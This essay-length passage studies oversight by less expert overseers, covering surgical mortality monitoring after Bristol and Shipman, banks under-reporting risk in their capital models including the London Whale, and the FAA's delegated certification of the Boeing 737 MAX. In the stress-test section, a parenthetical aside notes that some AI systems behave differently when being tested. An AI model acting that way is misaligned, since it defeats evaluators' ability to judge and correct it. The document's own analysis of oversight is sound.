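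With a plain running total, a surgeon's past record can also delay an alarm. After 500 ordinary operations at 10 percent risk, the total would stand at about −13. If the surgeon's eyesight then began to fail, it would take more than 550 further operations to reach the alarm. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend a version that never lets the total fall below zero. They simulated a surgeon with a normal 10 percent death rate who then loses six patients in a row. The recommended chart was over its alarm line in every run, while a popular alternative that subtracts actual from expected deaths was over its line in 32 percent of runs. However, a total that can't fall below zero will eventually reach the line by chance, even for a good surgeon.

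### When the alarm would have sounded

Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the test could have raised an alarm about Bristol after the 1991 national register of heart operations was published. Bolsin, an anaesthetist, was already worried by then, so the test would not have raised concerns sooner than an attentive colleague did. But an alarm based on a national register would have been much harder to dismiss than his private figures.

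Monitoring death rates would have raised an alarm about Shipman in 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and which doctors he is compared with. An alarm in 1985 would have come when at least 150 of his later victims were still alive, and one in 1997 only about a year before his arrest. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) gives the earlier date, but stresses that it is theoretical because nobody had data on the death rates of individual family doctors at the time. Both results also benefit from hindsight, since the researchers knew which doctors to look at.

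*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* gave the test a somewhat fairer trial, running it on 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007 and comparing the results with the state's own public reports. The test flagged six hospital-years at three hospitals, while the state's reports had named five at two hospitals. The automatic procedure came fairly close to the state's more laborious one, but both relied on statistics, and their agreement doesn't show that either was right about the hospitals.

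A hospital board with no surgeons on it could have used such a chart at Bristol. Its members could not have settled an argument between Bolsin and Wisheart about technique, but they could have seen a line cross a threshold and asked for the operations to stop while someone investigated. They would still have needed experts to estimate $p$, but those experts could have worked elsewhere and made the estimate before anyone knew whose results would look bad. The board could also have decided for itself where to set the threshold, by weighing extra deaths against the harm of investigating innocent surgeons.

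The test works only where there are many similar cases. A surgeon who operates on 50 babies a year would take about three years to trigger the alarm at a 10 percent risk, and one doing safe, routine operations might retire first. The results also have to arrive quickly. Heart surgeons can count deaths within 30 days, but an error whose effects appear ten years later would leave the chart flat. (Bank supervisors have an easier time with this when they compare a bank's daily forecasts of its losses with what it then lost.)

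### Who writes the record

Shipman could not hide a patient's death, but he could falsify the recorded cause. At the time, a doctor who had treated the patient completed the death certificate and sent it to the registrar. If the family wanted a cremation, another doctor also had to sign, but usually accepted Shipman's account. He also backdated entries in patients' notes, recording illnesses they had never had. The Shipman Inquiry's third report concluded that the system had failed both to deter him and to detect his crimes. The Health Foundation lists a single doctor's power to certify a death among the weaknesses the inquiry identified.

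Counting deaths avoids much of this problem, because the count does not depend on the cause. In 2001 Richard Baker, a professor of general practice, compared the number of certificates Shipman had signed for deaths at home or in his surgery with the number expected from other local doctors' records. He estimated an excess of 175 women and 49 men aged 65 or over. Spiegelhalter and Best point out that the inquiry confirmed almost exactly this number of victims in that age group a year later, after examining each case.

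England and Wales did not change the certificate rules for all deaths until 9 September 2024. *An overview of the death certification reforms* (2024) explains that the doctor who treated the patient still proposes a cause of death, but a *medical examiner* must now check it unless a coroner is investigating. The examiner, a senior doctor who had no part in the patient's care, reads the medical records, gives the family a chance to raise concerns, and sends the certificate to the registrar.

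An examiner who read only Shipman's notes could have been misled by the illnesses he had invented. Talking to the family would have been more promising, since relatives often knew that the patient had been well that morning. Shipman also recorded being present at nearly one in five of his patients' deaths, compared with about one in a hundred for other local doctors. An examiner who handled every death in Hyde might have noticed the difference.

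According to NHS England's *National Medical Examiner's report for 2025*, examiners reviewed about 501,000 deaths in the first full year, spoke to the next of kin in 97 percent of cases, and sent about 36,000 deaths for further review of the care. The report's examples include concerns about a family doctors' practice that had left things out of patients' notes. NHS England accepts that the effect on safety is hard to measure, and an evaluation by the University of Birmingham was still under way.

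Examiners also do not all seem to apply the same standard. In Wales they referred 31 percent of deaths for further review, compared with 6 percent in England. The Welsh referrals come under separate quality standards, which may explain most of the difference, but some of it probably comes from differences among the examiners, as with American medical boards.

### Innocent doctors and Lucia de Berk

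A test that rarely gives a false alarm for one surgeon can give an overseer too many to investigate when it is applied to every doctor. Researchers at Imperial College London tried a version of the test on 1,009 family doctors for the Shipman Inquiry, using data from 1993 to 1999. It flagged twelve doctors, including Shipman. According to Spiegelhalter and Best, the other eleven had many patients in care homes, which probably explained the deaths. At the same rate, the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have produced about 300 false alarms. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) discusses a system that monitors more than 200,000 indicators of excess deaths. If each had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the regulator would have about 2,000 to investigate.

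An alarm is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that one surgeon in a thousand doubles the odds of death. When a surgeon's chart reaches 4.6, the results are 99 times as likely to come from such a surgeon as from an ordinary one. But the odds were 999 to 1 against this surgeon being a bad one before the results came in, so the chance is still only 9 percent. Spiegelhalter and Best recommend treating an alarm as the start of a careful investigation that first rules out data errors and unusual patients.

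The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk was badly harmed by a failure to do this. After a baby died on her shift in September 2001, her hospital in The Hague looked for earlier suspicious deaths and emergencies and found that a striking number had happened on her shifts. An expert told the court that the chance of such a coincidence was one in 342 million. The court convicted her of four murders in 2003, and an appeal court raised the number to seven the next year.

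The figure was nonsense, partly because the expert had calculated a probability for each ward and multiplied them together. By the same method, a nurse with an average record on twenty wards, with a one-in-two chance on each, would get a combined probability of about one in a million. Hospital staff also already suspected de Berk when they decided which events were suspicious. The statistician Richard Gill and colleagues later showed that ordinary differences between nurses could raise the chance to about one in 25. The appeal court said it did not rely on the calculation, but the pattern had probably influenced how doctors read the medical evidence. De Berk spent more than six years in prison before a court acquitted her in 2010.

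The doctor under scrutiny should not control the records, and her case, unlike Shipman's, shows that the people who suspect him shouldn't either. A test like Spiegelhalter's is safer than the one in The Hague because the overseer sets the alarm threshold in advance, applies it to everyone, and counts all deaths without first deciding which look suspicious. But it can't distinguish a high death rate caused by murder from one caused by treating a care home full of very old patients.

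### Surgeons who avoid the sickest patients

The Bristol inquiry wanted patients to be able to see how hospitals and surgical units compared, and the British government went further by promising to publish individual surgeons' death rates. In response, *Surgeon specific mortality in adult cardiac surgery* (Bridgewater, Grayson and colleagues, 2003) compared surgeons' crude death rates with rates adjusted for their patients' risk. A worry about crude rates is that a surgeon can improve them by refusing to operate on the patients most likely to die.

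In principle, the risk-adjusted score removes this temptation. A patient with an even chance of dying adds 0.29 to the total if she dies and subtracts 0.41 if she lives, so on average she does not raise a good surgeon's total. But surgeons may not trust the model. They can see that a patient is frail in ways no database records, and if she dies, she will be counted as an easier case than she was.

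American evidence suggests that many surgeons did respond this way. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. In a survey of Pennsylvania's heart surgeons, 63 percent said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients. The economist David Dranove and colleagues compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after publication, and found that surgery had shifted towards healthier patients and that sicker patients did worse. However, Bridgewater and colleagues later studied more than 25,000 bypass operations in north-west England and found that death rates fell after publication, with no sign that surgeons were turning away high-risk patients. The British surgeons may have had more faith in the risk adjustment, or less to lose from poor results.

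Surgeons can also make their patients look sicker on paper. After New York began publishing its figures, the share of bypass patients with recorded chronic lung disease more than doubled. Better record-keeping probably explains some of the increase. But if a surgeon reports a risk of 18 percent for patients whose true risk is 10 percent, this hides a doubling of their odds of death. Someone other than the surgeon therefore has to check the inputs to $p$ as well as the deaths.

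An overseer can avoid some of these problems by keeping the charts private, since a surgeon has less reason to fear one bad month. But parents must then rely, as they did at Bristol, on a hospital to act on figures they cannot see.

### Regular checks on every doctor

The Bristol inquiry noted that hospital consultants did not have to keep their skills up to date, and called for compulsory revalidation. The GMC already had plans for this, but Smith criticised them in her fifth Shipman report in December 2004. The Irish Times' *Shipman report criticises UK medical watchdog* quotes her view that the GMC had "focused too much on being fair to doctors". In *Building on the GMC's achievements*, Catto (2005), the GMC's president, called her analysis thorough and said that better death certification and tighter control of drugs would help to stop another Shipman. Revalidation finally began in December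 2012.

Every practising doctor in Britain now has an annual appraisal, usually with another doctor. The doctor being appraised brings evidence of training, complaints and serious incidents, along with feedback from colleagues and patients. About every five years, a senior doctor called a *responsible officer* recommends that the GMC renew the doctor's licence or defer the decision. Doctors do not have to pass an exam, and no particular death rate disqualifies them.

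The clearest change is that doctors now have regular appraisals. Before 2012, many went years without one. An evaluation commissioned by the GMC and published in 2018 found that revalidation had made appraisal routine, but many doctors said it had not changed how they practised, and few patients knew it existed. A separate study found that more hospital consultants gave up practice after revalidation began, but their patients' death rates gave little sign that those leaving were the worst doctors.

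Revalidation might have helped at Bristol, where an appraiser from another hospital could have asked the surgeons to explain their results. It would have been less likely to catch Shipman, because his patients liked him and he would have chosen much of the evidence himself.

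## Bank supervisors and the banks' own risk models

A bank's traders produce a result every working day, whereas a surgeon may take years to produce enough results for a chart like Spiegelhalter's. Under rules agreed in 1996, supervisors use those daily results to check the bank's own estimate of how much it could lose, which they would struggle to calculate themselves.

That number helps to set the bank's *capital requirement*, the minimum funding that must come from its owners instead of depositors and other lenders. If the owners supplied $8 of every $100 that a bank has lent, borrowers can fail to repay $8 before anyone else loses money. Owners often want to supply less, because a smaller stake earns a higher return in good years, and governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue banks in bad years.

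### Why supervisors relied on the banks

The first international rules, from 1988, took little expertise to apply. The Basel Committee, where supervisors from the main banking countries agree on common standards, sorted assets into a few groups. A bank needed capital equal to 8 percent of a company loan, whether the borrower was a solid manufacturer or a struggling restaurant. As Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) recount in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, critics soon objected that riskier loans in each group earned more interest but needed no extra capital, which rewarded banks for finding worse borrowers.

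Fixing this required a separate risk estimate for each asset, and the banks had the data and the mathematicians to produce them. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk (Digest Summary)* (Houben, 2018) reports that regulators usually rely on banks' own figures because the industry is too complex for them to do the analysis. The 1996 rules let banks use their own models to estimate trading losses. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, extended this to loans.

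Supervisors still had to approve each model, and German banks had to show that they had already used a loan model for at least three years. But many banks ran more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. A good supervisor could analyze and understand one model but not hundreds at once, so the capability gap was partly a shortage of staff and time.

### The traffic-light test

A trading model produces a *value at risk*, the daily loss that a set of investments should exceed on only one day in a hundred. If the value at risk is $10 million, the bank should lose more than $10 million on two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. The value at risk does not measure how much more the bank could lose on those days.

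Slightly simplified, the 1996 rules turned value at risk into a capital requirement $K$ like this:

$$K = m \times \sqrt{10} \times \text{VaR}$$

The factor $\sqrt{10}$ scales a one-day figure to ten days, because a bank may need that long to sell its investments. The multiplier $m$ is a safety margin that starts at 3. With a multiplier of 3, a one-day value at risk of $10 million means a capital requirement of about $95 million.

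The multiplier rises if the model does badly in a *backtest*, a comparison of its past predictions with what happened. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996), the supervisor counts *exceptions*, the days in the past year when the bank lost more than its value at risk. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, with no penalty. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier usually rises to between 3.4 and 3.85. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier rises to 4 and the supervisor investigates.

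Anyone can do this count without understanding the model, but luck affects the result. If each day is independent of the others, the chance that an accurate model has five or more exceptions is

$$1 - \sum_{n=0}^{4} \binom{250}{n}\, 0.01^{n}\, 0.99^{250-n} = 0.108$$

An accurate model will therefore land outside the green zone about 11 percent of the time. The Committee did the same calculation for models that understate risk:

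| How often losses really exceed the value at risk | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of days (accurate) | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2% of days | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% of days | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 4% of days | 3% | 43% | 55% |
| 5% of days | 0.5% | 19% | 81% |

A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate passes 44 percent of the time. If the bank's profits and losses follow a bell curve, such a model understates value at risk by only about 12 percent. Four years of data would make the test much more reliable. With a limit of 14 exceptions over that period, an accurate model would fail about 8 percent of the time, and the same bad model would pass only about 10 percent of the time. But by then the bank would probably have changed both its investments and its model.

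The Basel Committee acknowledged that no single threshold would catch most bad models without also catching many good ones, so it put the burden of proof on the bank. In the yellow zone, the supervisor should raise the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is sound, for example with separate results for each group of traders. This is a sensible rule for an overseer who knows less than the agent, since the bank can explain its own exceptions much better than the supervisor can.

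The penalty may not offset the capital a bank saves by understating its risk. Suppose a bank reports half its true value at risk. If its returns follow a bell curve, it will have about 30 exceptions a year, far into the red zone, and its multiplier will rise to 4. Four times half the true figure is two-thirds of the capital the bank would need if it reported accurately. The larger threat is that the supervisor will forbid the bank to use its model, as the 1996 rules suggest for severe problems.

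### Losses too rare to test

Suppose a group of traders sells insurance against a market crash. They collect small premiums almost every day, and about once a century a crash costs them $2 billion. The chance of a crash on any day is about 1 in 25,000, so their value at risk can be close to zero. A year of backtesting has a 99 percent chance of passing without a crash.

Waiting ten years would hardly help a supervisor judge how often crashes come. Suppose the supervisor starts out thinking that a rate of one crash a century is as likely as one every twenty years. The chance of ten years without a crash is 90 percent in the first case and 60 percent in the second, so after ten such years the supervisor should be only 60 percent confident that the lower rate is right. Basel II's formula for loans is meant to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand, and no bank has records that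 could test that.

Exceptions also come in clusters, which the calculation behind the table ignores. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Accurate models should have produced 0.63 exceptions per quarter, and the average was 0.54. But the banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. A supervisor who relied on the backtest before the financial crisis would have thought the models were too cautious.

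### Strategic under-reporting

A bank that wants a lower capital requirement can choose assumptions that make its assets look safer, and a supervisor cannot easily distinguish this from an honest mistake. Behn and colleagues used the staged introduction of Basel II in Germany to look for this behavior. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 adopted their own risk models for loans, and these banks made about half of the loans. They moved their loans to the new system gradually, as supervisors approved each model. The same company could therefore have loans from two banks, one whose risk estimate determined the capital requirement for its loan and one whose estimate did not yet affect it.

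Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year. The estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower where they affected capital requirements. Correcting them would have raised the capital requirement for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

The errors were proportionally largest for the loans that looked safest, where a small reduction in the estimate also lowered the capital requirement the most. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06 percent would default and 0.53 percent did. If the banks had used actual default rates for all their modelled loans, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76 percent more for the part of the loans without collateral.

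The new models were slightly better than the others at ranking borrowers by their risk of default, so the banks' expertise was real. But their estimates of that risk were too low overall. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, which suggests that they knew about the risk.

Behn and colleagues consider an explanation that does not involve cheating. A company tends to borrow from the bank whose model rates it least risky, so the loans a bank makes will do worse than its model predicts. This may account for some of the gap, but it does not explain the higher interest rates, and it fits poorly with the finding that banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates for the same company in the same year.

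Supervisors checked models one at a time and did not see the interest rates, so they could have missed a pattern that was clear across 45 banks. There may also have been *capture*, in which an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees. The German data do not show which explanation is correct.

Begley and colleagues found similar behaviour in trading. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, bringing the total to about three times the usual number. They compared each bank with its own average and removed changes that affected all banks in a given quarter. Greater risk-taking alone cannot explain the result, because a bank that reported its risk honestly would report a higher value at risk and have no more exceptions than before.

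A bank that loses a lot of money may simply have a bad model, which would explain both its low capital and its exceptions. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. Banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just inside the green zone. A model is unlikely to get much worse at exactly the fifth exception, but a bank already in the yellow zone has less to lose from another one. The comparison must rest on few cases, because there were only 16 banks and most of the exceptions came in one crisis.

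Two other studies support this finding. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) found that when several banks shared a large loan, those with less capital reported lower risk. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with low capital chose less conservative methods for calculating value at risk. Supervisors therefore seem to get the least reliable figures from the banks they have most reason to worry about.

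### The London Whale

In December 2011 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, told its Chief Investment Office to reduce the risk-weighted assets that determined the bank's capital requirement. The office invested the bank's spare deposits, and its London traders held a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. The traders estimated that selling enough of the portfolio to do this would cost $400 million to $516 million, according to *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013), a letter from Senator Carl Levin to bank regulators. They bought offsetting positions instead, in trades so large that the press called the trader behind them the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) reports that the portfolio grew from $51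 billion to $157 billion in three months and lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit on value at risk. The bank raised the limit temporarily and then approved a new model, which cut the office's figure from $132 million to $66 million. CFO reported that staff calculated the new figure in spreadsheets, a process that the bank's own reviewers called "error prone". According to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which lowered the value at risk by making prices look half as volatile as they were. In April the bank published an average value at risk of $67 million for the office. In May it went back to the old model and corrected this to $129 million.

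The traders also partly controlled the loss figures a backtest would use. Derivatives like these have no single market price, and from late January the traders valued them at the favourable end of the price range. By 16 March they had reported losses of $161 million for the year, but midpoint prices would have given $593 million. A backtest based on the reported figures could have missed exceptions, much as Harold Shipman's notes hid the real causes of his patients' deaths.

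Another of the bank's models, however, estimated in February that the office could lose $6.3 billion in a very bad year, almost exactly what it went on to lose. A senior risk manager dismissed the estimate as "garbage". The bank's experts had produced good information about the risk, but the office that would have had to stop trading did not want to believe it.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that supervised the bank, received reports showing that the bank had broken its risk limits hundreds of times. Agency officials told the Senate that they had concentrated on parts of the bank they thought were riskier, according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* (2013). One of them agreed that the new risk measurements should have been a red flag. Even a supervisor who did not understand credit derivatives could have asked why a risk figure had halved while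 the portfolio was growing.

JPMorgan still made a record profit in 2012, so the losses did not threaten the bank. But Levin took the losses as evidence that regulators should give banks less discretion and push them towards standardised models.

### Rules the supervisor can check

After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee added rules that depend less on banks' estimates. The *leverage ratio* requires a bank's capital to be at least 3 percent of its total assets and some other commitments, however risky they are. Under the *output floor*, agreed in 2017, a bank can use its models, but its total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5 percent of what the standard rules would give.

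Suppose a bank has €100 billion of mortgages. Its models give them an average risk weight of 15 percent, while the standard rules give 30 percent. With a capital requirement of 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, the bank would need €1.2 billion of capital based on its models alone. The output floor raises this to €1.74 billion, and the leverage ratio requires €3 billion. The bank has to meet the highest of the three, so making its mortgages look even safer would not reduce the capital it needs.

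Supervisors can also run a *stress test*, which estimates how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession, for example one with unemployment at 10 percent and house prices down by a third. This addresses the main weakness of backtests, because supervisors don't have to wait for a rare disaster to happen. But the imagined scenario has to include the right risks. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet part of the Federal Reserve's stress tests, and the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed very low interest rates.

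The Fed estimates the losses with its own models, which it long kept largely secret. Banks sued in December 2024, arguing that the Fed should let the public comment on the models and scenarios. The following October the Fed proposed to publish them. It is fairer to let banks see the rules that determine their capital, but they will then find it easier to choose assets that do well in the test. (Some AI systems raise a related problem by behaving differently when somebody tests them.)

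The last remedy is to take away a bank's permission to use a model. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* extends backtesting to individual trading desks, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year has to use the standard rules. This limit would remove only very bad models. By the Committee's 1996 figures, a model with five times the expected number of exceptions would stay within it about half the time.

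National rules differ a good deal in 2026:

| | Output floor | Leverage ratio | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 55% in 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030, with some concessions after that | 3%, plus an extra amount for the largest banks | Every two years; banks estimate their own losses and supervisors challenge them |
| United Kingdom | Begins in January 2027 and reaches 72.5% in 2030 | 3.25%, not counting deposits at the central bank | Every two years since 2025; banks estimate losses and the Bank of England adjusts them |
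| United States | No 72.5% floor, but a 2010 law makes large banks meet the ordinary standard requirements in full | 3%, plus an extra amount for the largest banks, which regulators reduced from April 2026 | Every year, with the Fed's own models |

American regulators proposed in July 2023 to stop banks using their own models for loans. They estimated that the full proposal would raise capital requirements for large banks by about 16 percent. Banks campaigned hard against it, including with television advertisements. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision, outlined a weaker version with an increase of about 9 percent for the largest banks. His successor, Michelle Bowman, has favoured an even weaker version. The EU and Britain have delayed their new rules for trading, partly to avoid holding their banks to stricter rules than American banks face.

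### What crude rules get wrong

Banks reply that simple rules require too much capital for safe assets and too little for risky ones. This is a serious objection, as the bank with €100 billion of mortgages shows. The leverage ratio already requires €3 billion of capital, so the bank could replace about a quarter of its mortgages with ordinary company loans before its risk-based requirement reached that amount. The company loans would earn more interest and need no extra capital. The same problem originally led supervisors to use banks' models.

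Standard risk weights can also be badly wrong. European rules gave Greek government bonds a weight of zero, and in 2012 private investors lost more than half the face value of their Greek bonds. Northern European banks complain that the output floor ignores the very small losses on their mortgages over several decades, although a few decades of small losses are weak evidence about a rare housing crash. American regulators accepted part of the industry's argument when they loosened the leverage ratio in 2026, saying that the old version discouraged banks from holding and trading safe US government bonds.

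But using their own models did not reliably lead banks to make safer loans either. In Germany, the banks with models expanded their lending by about 9 percent relative to the others, especially to companies with low estimated risk, and those were the loans whose risk they understated most. Behn and colleagues also doubt that supervisors could solve the problem by writing the models themselves, because banks would learn to exploit those too.

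Using both kinds of rule limits the damage from each. The leverage ratio matters most when a bank's models make its assets look very safe, and the risk-based requirement takes over if the bank responds by buying much riskier assets. The economists Jonathan Acosta-Smith, Michael Grill and Jan Hannes Lang found that European banks that had to raise more capital because of the leverage ratio took slightly more risk, but the extra capital more than made up for this, and the banks became less likely to get into serious trouble.

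## The Boeing 737 MAX: certification done by the manufacturer's staff

Banks with approved models calculate part of their own capital requirement, but their employees work only for the bank. Under *delegated certification*, which American aircraft makers use, some of the manufacturer's employees also make findings on the regulator's behalf, including the finding that a design meets the safety rules. About 1,500 people at Boeing had such powers while the company was developing the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

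### Why the regulator delegates

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve a new airliner before an American airline can fly it. Approval requires checking a huge number of calculations and tests, and the people who understand them best usually work for the manufacturer (as they do when AI developers assess their own systems). The FAA has delegated some of this work for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries also delegate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, explains that the FAA meant to hand over routine work and keep anything new or critical for itself.

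The FAA used to appoint these designees itself. Boeing paid many of them, but a contact at the FAA supervised each one's work. In 2005 the FAA created a system, fully introduced in 2009, that let Boeing choose its own designees, who now dealt with the FAA's engineers through Boeing's managers. This saved the FAA a lot of enquiries. But a former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. In the engineer's view, the new system had no such check.

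The FAA also delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks, and by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91.

The airline safety record, which defenders of the system cite, is only partly due to the FAA's certification and is a poor guide to the safety of a new airliner. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, put the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. In the United States, one airline passenger had died in more than ten years. Better engines, pilot training and collision warnings also deserve credit for this record, and the American figure leaves out both MAX crashes because they happened to foreign airlines abroad. The MAX had crashed twice in roughly half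 a million flights when regulators grounded it, which is about ten times the worldwide average rate.

### One system's route through certification

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two vanes on its fuselage that measured the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

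Whether that was acceptable depended on how bad a malfunction would be. Slightly simplified, the usual guidance sets these limits:

| Class of failure | Effect | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major | More work for the pilots and a smaller safety margin | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Pilots can barely cope, and a few people may die | Once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion flight hours, and never from a single fault |

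Suppose a sensor gives a badly false reading once in a million flight hours. A system that relies on that sensor alone easily passes if a false reading's effect is classed as "major", misses the limit by a factor of ten if it is "hazardous", and falls far short if it is "catastrophic". If the system acted only when two sensors agreed, and the sensors failed independently, both would be wrong in the same hour about once in a trillion hours.

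Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major hazard because it expected pilots to recognise and correct it within a few seconds. FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. But in a simulator in November 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. One slow response is not much data, but it was a good reason to run more tests, because MCAS's reliance on a single sensor was acceptable only if pilots reacted quickly.

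MCAS was then still fairly weak, meant for steep, tightening turns at high speed that airline pilots rarely fly. Flight tests showed that the MAX needed similar help at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a version that could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. This version also no longer needed a second kind of sensor to detect a sharp manoeuvre before it acted. The Joint Authorities Technical Review described a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

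### The two crashes

The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic in Bali fitted the aircraft with a second-hand sensor. Indonesia's accident report of October 2019 found that a repair shop had miscalibrated it by about 21 degrees. On the next flight, MCAS kept pushing the nose down until a third pilot riding in the cockpit helped the crew switch off power to the stabiliser. The captain didn't mention this in the maintenance log. On 29 October 2018, the next crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

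On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight failed just after take-off. The pilots cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS activated again. The plane crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board.

Investigators did not blame Boeing alone. The Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors, including poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. American and French investigators complained that Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, included too little about the pilots, who had left the engines at take-off power. Better crews might have saved both aircraft, as the crew on the Lion Air plane's previous flight did. But Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that ordinary pilots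 would cope, and most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS.

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the MAX had complied with the regulations, and it may well have. Boeing certified it as a variant of the original 737, which dates from 1967, so the regulations required review only of what had changed and what the changes affected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that Boeing had followed this process, but that the process handled the combined effect of many changes badly. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary asked experts whether certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer, and they consistently said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new aircraft would have needed a modern crew-alerting system. His argument is stronger on the alerts than on MCAS, since a new aircraft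 could also have been certified with a wrong assumption about pilots.

### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. The discount could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million in total. In 2013 Boeing employees noted that calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification work and training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a designee agreed.

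Hours after managers approved the stronger MCAS in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA's training specialists agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Even the project's chief engineer, who had approved the redesign, said he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

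Boeing's designees knew much of this. At least four had seen the ten-second test result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 a designee asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS, and in 2016 a designee raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly. Colleagues mostly explained these concerns away, and nobody took them further. No rule required designees to report them.

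Some of the information reached the FAA but not everyone there who needed it. The agency's test pilots knew about the redesign because they flew the aircraft, but they did not tell the office that supervised Boeing or the specialists who decided on training. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) is fair to emphasise Boeing's failure to brief regulators adequately, but nobody at the FAA was responsible for putting together information about the whole aircraft.

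### Pressure on the designees

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39 percent said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The two senior managers of the MAX programme later said they knew of the survey but did not think undue pressure was a significant issue. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) notes that the international reviewers also found signs of such pressure.

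A designee who raised a concern with the FAA might annoy the people who decided his pay and promotion. Keeping quiet usually broke no rule, and the FAA seldom removed anyone; one removal took more than three years. Feaver's reasoning about generals implies that silence was the less risky choice, even for an engineer who cared about safety. To their credit, several designees raised the right questions inside Boeing.

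### An agency losing its expertise

The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. That was one engineer for every 62 designees. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some were new to the work. Insurance Journal (2019) quotes the finding that too few FAA specialists worked on the MAX and that they knew too little about MCAS.

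Delegation probably made this shortage worse, because engineers learn to judge flight-control systems by working on them. The international reviewers thought the FAA's engineers might have lacked the insight to assess the MAX because they had been so little involved. An agency in this position has good reason to delegate the next task too. The FAA at first kept the safety documents for MCAS, then passed them to Boeing.

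The Department of Transportation's inspector general warned in 2015 that the FAA's checks on designees often turned up paperwork errors instead of dangerous faults. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions with jobs to protect correctly warned the agency that auditing designs after approval would let unsafe aircraft into service.

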